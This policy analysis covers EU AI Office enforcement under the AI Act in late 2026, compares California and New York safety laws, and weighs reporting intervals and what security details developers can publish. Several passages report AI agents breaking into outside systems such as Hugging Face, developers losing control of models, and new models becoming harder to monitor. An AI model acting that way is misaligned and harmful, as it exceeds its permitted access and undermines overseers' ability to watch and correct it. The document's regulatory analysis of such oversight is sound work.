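Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could be fined up to EUR 1.2 billion. The AI Office began with requests for information.

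The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. A legal guide on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that date must be wrong, because Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in an interview published on 26 August that the requests went out "this week" (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

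Accounts also differ on whether companies had to answer. The document was titled "Simple request for information", and a Commission spokesman used similar words, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Some EU rules let a company ignore a simple request, but Mondaq describes that freedom only for requests about AI systems, the products built on models. For the models themselves, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the information. Virkkunen had said beforehand that information requests would become "mandatory" in August, Pisonero Hernández reported.

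The requests were therefore binding, but the Commission can fine a company for not replying only if the company also ignores a second request, according to Euractiv. It can also fine a company for a false or misleading answer. Every company replied, Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

The Commission sent more than 30 companies requests, most of them about copyright and training data. It sent the safety and security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It did not name these developers, and it left out some others that it was already in close contact with. On security, it asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and especially how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor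 models after release.

A complete Model Report should already answer much of this. The Commission may have asked because some reports were too vague, or because some of the companies had not signed the Code.

### What followed by December 2026

According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the European Commission was building its own secure test environments by mid-September so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements. The Commission reports that its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about how well people can still monitor the newest models.

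On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there were, where they happened, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen named only those two companies as recipients, although, as Soares reported, Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test.

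Euronews described the Commission's inquiries in October as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO. As far as press reports show, the Commission had not publicly opened formal proceedings or fined a developer under these rules by early December.

If the European Commission takes further action, it will follow its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, including the weights, the source code and the machines that run it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it gives the developer at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

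### Reviews and audits under US state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The EU Code has no comparable regular report on models that a company uses only internally.

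California's rules on reporting thefts are less demanding than the EU's. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. That harm might come a year after the theft or not at all, so a developer that has to report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days might never have to report it in California. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will set a usual deadline of 72 hours.

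Neither state requires developers to hire an independent auditor. California's developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and protections, but they can decide how extensive that checking is. The law relies more on penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers that break their own frameworks or make false statements about the risks. A false claim about security could therefore lead to a fine, but only if someone discovers it.

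### Whether the intervals are short enough

AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, the length will grow about 2.4-fold between two Model Reports and almost sixfold between two framework assessments. Security measures that a developer set in January for the whole year could be inadequate by autumn.

Each new model needs its own report, so a company that releases models quickly reports more often than every six months anyway. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. The six-month deadline therefore matters mainly for a company that rarely releases models but keeps making small changes to an existing one.

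The 12-month interval is harder to defend. Between April and September 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network for the first time, agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level. Each could have justified an early framework assessment at more than one company. But the developer decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" to start one, and a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

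Much shorter intervals would have drawbacks too. If ten developers each reported on one model, they would produce 20 reports a year at six-month intervals and 120 at monthly intervals. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express, and the legislator Brando Benifei considers that far too few. Companies might also copy most of each report from the previous one.

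A short quarterly security statement would be a better addition than extra full reports. It could list new places where the developer stores weights, the number of people with access, red-team results and serious unfixed flaws. These can change even when the model doesn't, and officials could read the statement in minutes. California's quarterly summaries on internal use show that a law can require something similar.

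### What outsiders can check when details stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some security details secret. A list of the buildings that hold model weights, or of unfixed flaws, would save an attacker months of work. But secrecy also protects careless developers from criticism, and customers cannot tell whether a developer is withholding details to prevent attacks or to hide poor security.

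Designers of encryption have long worked on the principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Some security measures meet that standard. A cap on outgoing data works whether or not a thief knows about it. Guards' routines and staff vetting do not meet it as well, because a spy who knows them can plan around them. A developer could therefore divide the information in this way:

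| Subject | Reasonable to publish | Better kept for officials and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The Security Goal | The routes that the developer considers weakest |
| Access to weights | The approximate number of people | Their names, roles and places of work |
| Outside reviews | The reviewer, date, scope and overall verdict | The full findings |
| Red-teaming | How many attempts reached the weights | The methods that worked |
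| Known flaws | The typical time to repair a serious one | Flaws that are still open |

Outsiders could compare such figures from year to year and between companies, and check them against events, such as a security firm breaking into a system that the developer had described as well protected. California already requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the full text for five years. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its confidential report. A court could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the report after an incident, though it would not show that the report is true.

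Employees can expose false claims that outsiders cannot test. For example, an engineer may know that the register of copies of the model's weights is incomplete long before an auditor asks for it. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and the chapter lists not retaliating against them as one sign of a healthy risk culture. However, staff can only report problems they know about, and they become less likely to know about them as companies restrict access to information.

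The public has to rely on the AI Office for most of the secret details. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU must build the capacity to verify them. Legal powers do not guarantee quick access. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an official admitted that this could happen again.

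Deeper checking also creates new security risks. An office that holds unredacted reports from most of the leading developers is an obvious target for spies, because one break-in could reveal how several companies guard their weights. The European Commission may also require a developer to stop logging the Commission's access during an evaluation. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but it removes one way of noticing a thief who uses an evaluator's login. Before the evaluation begins, the two sides should agree on a substitute, such as a log that only the Commission can read and a strict limit on outgoing data.
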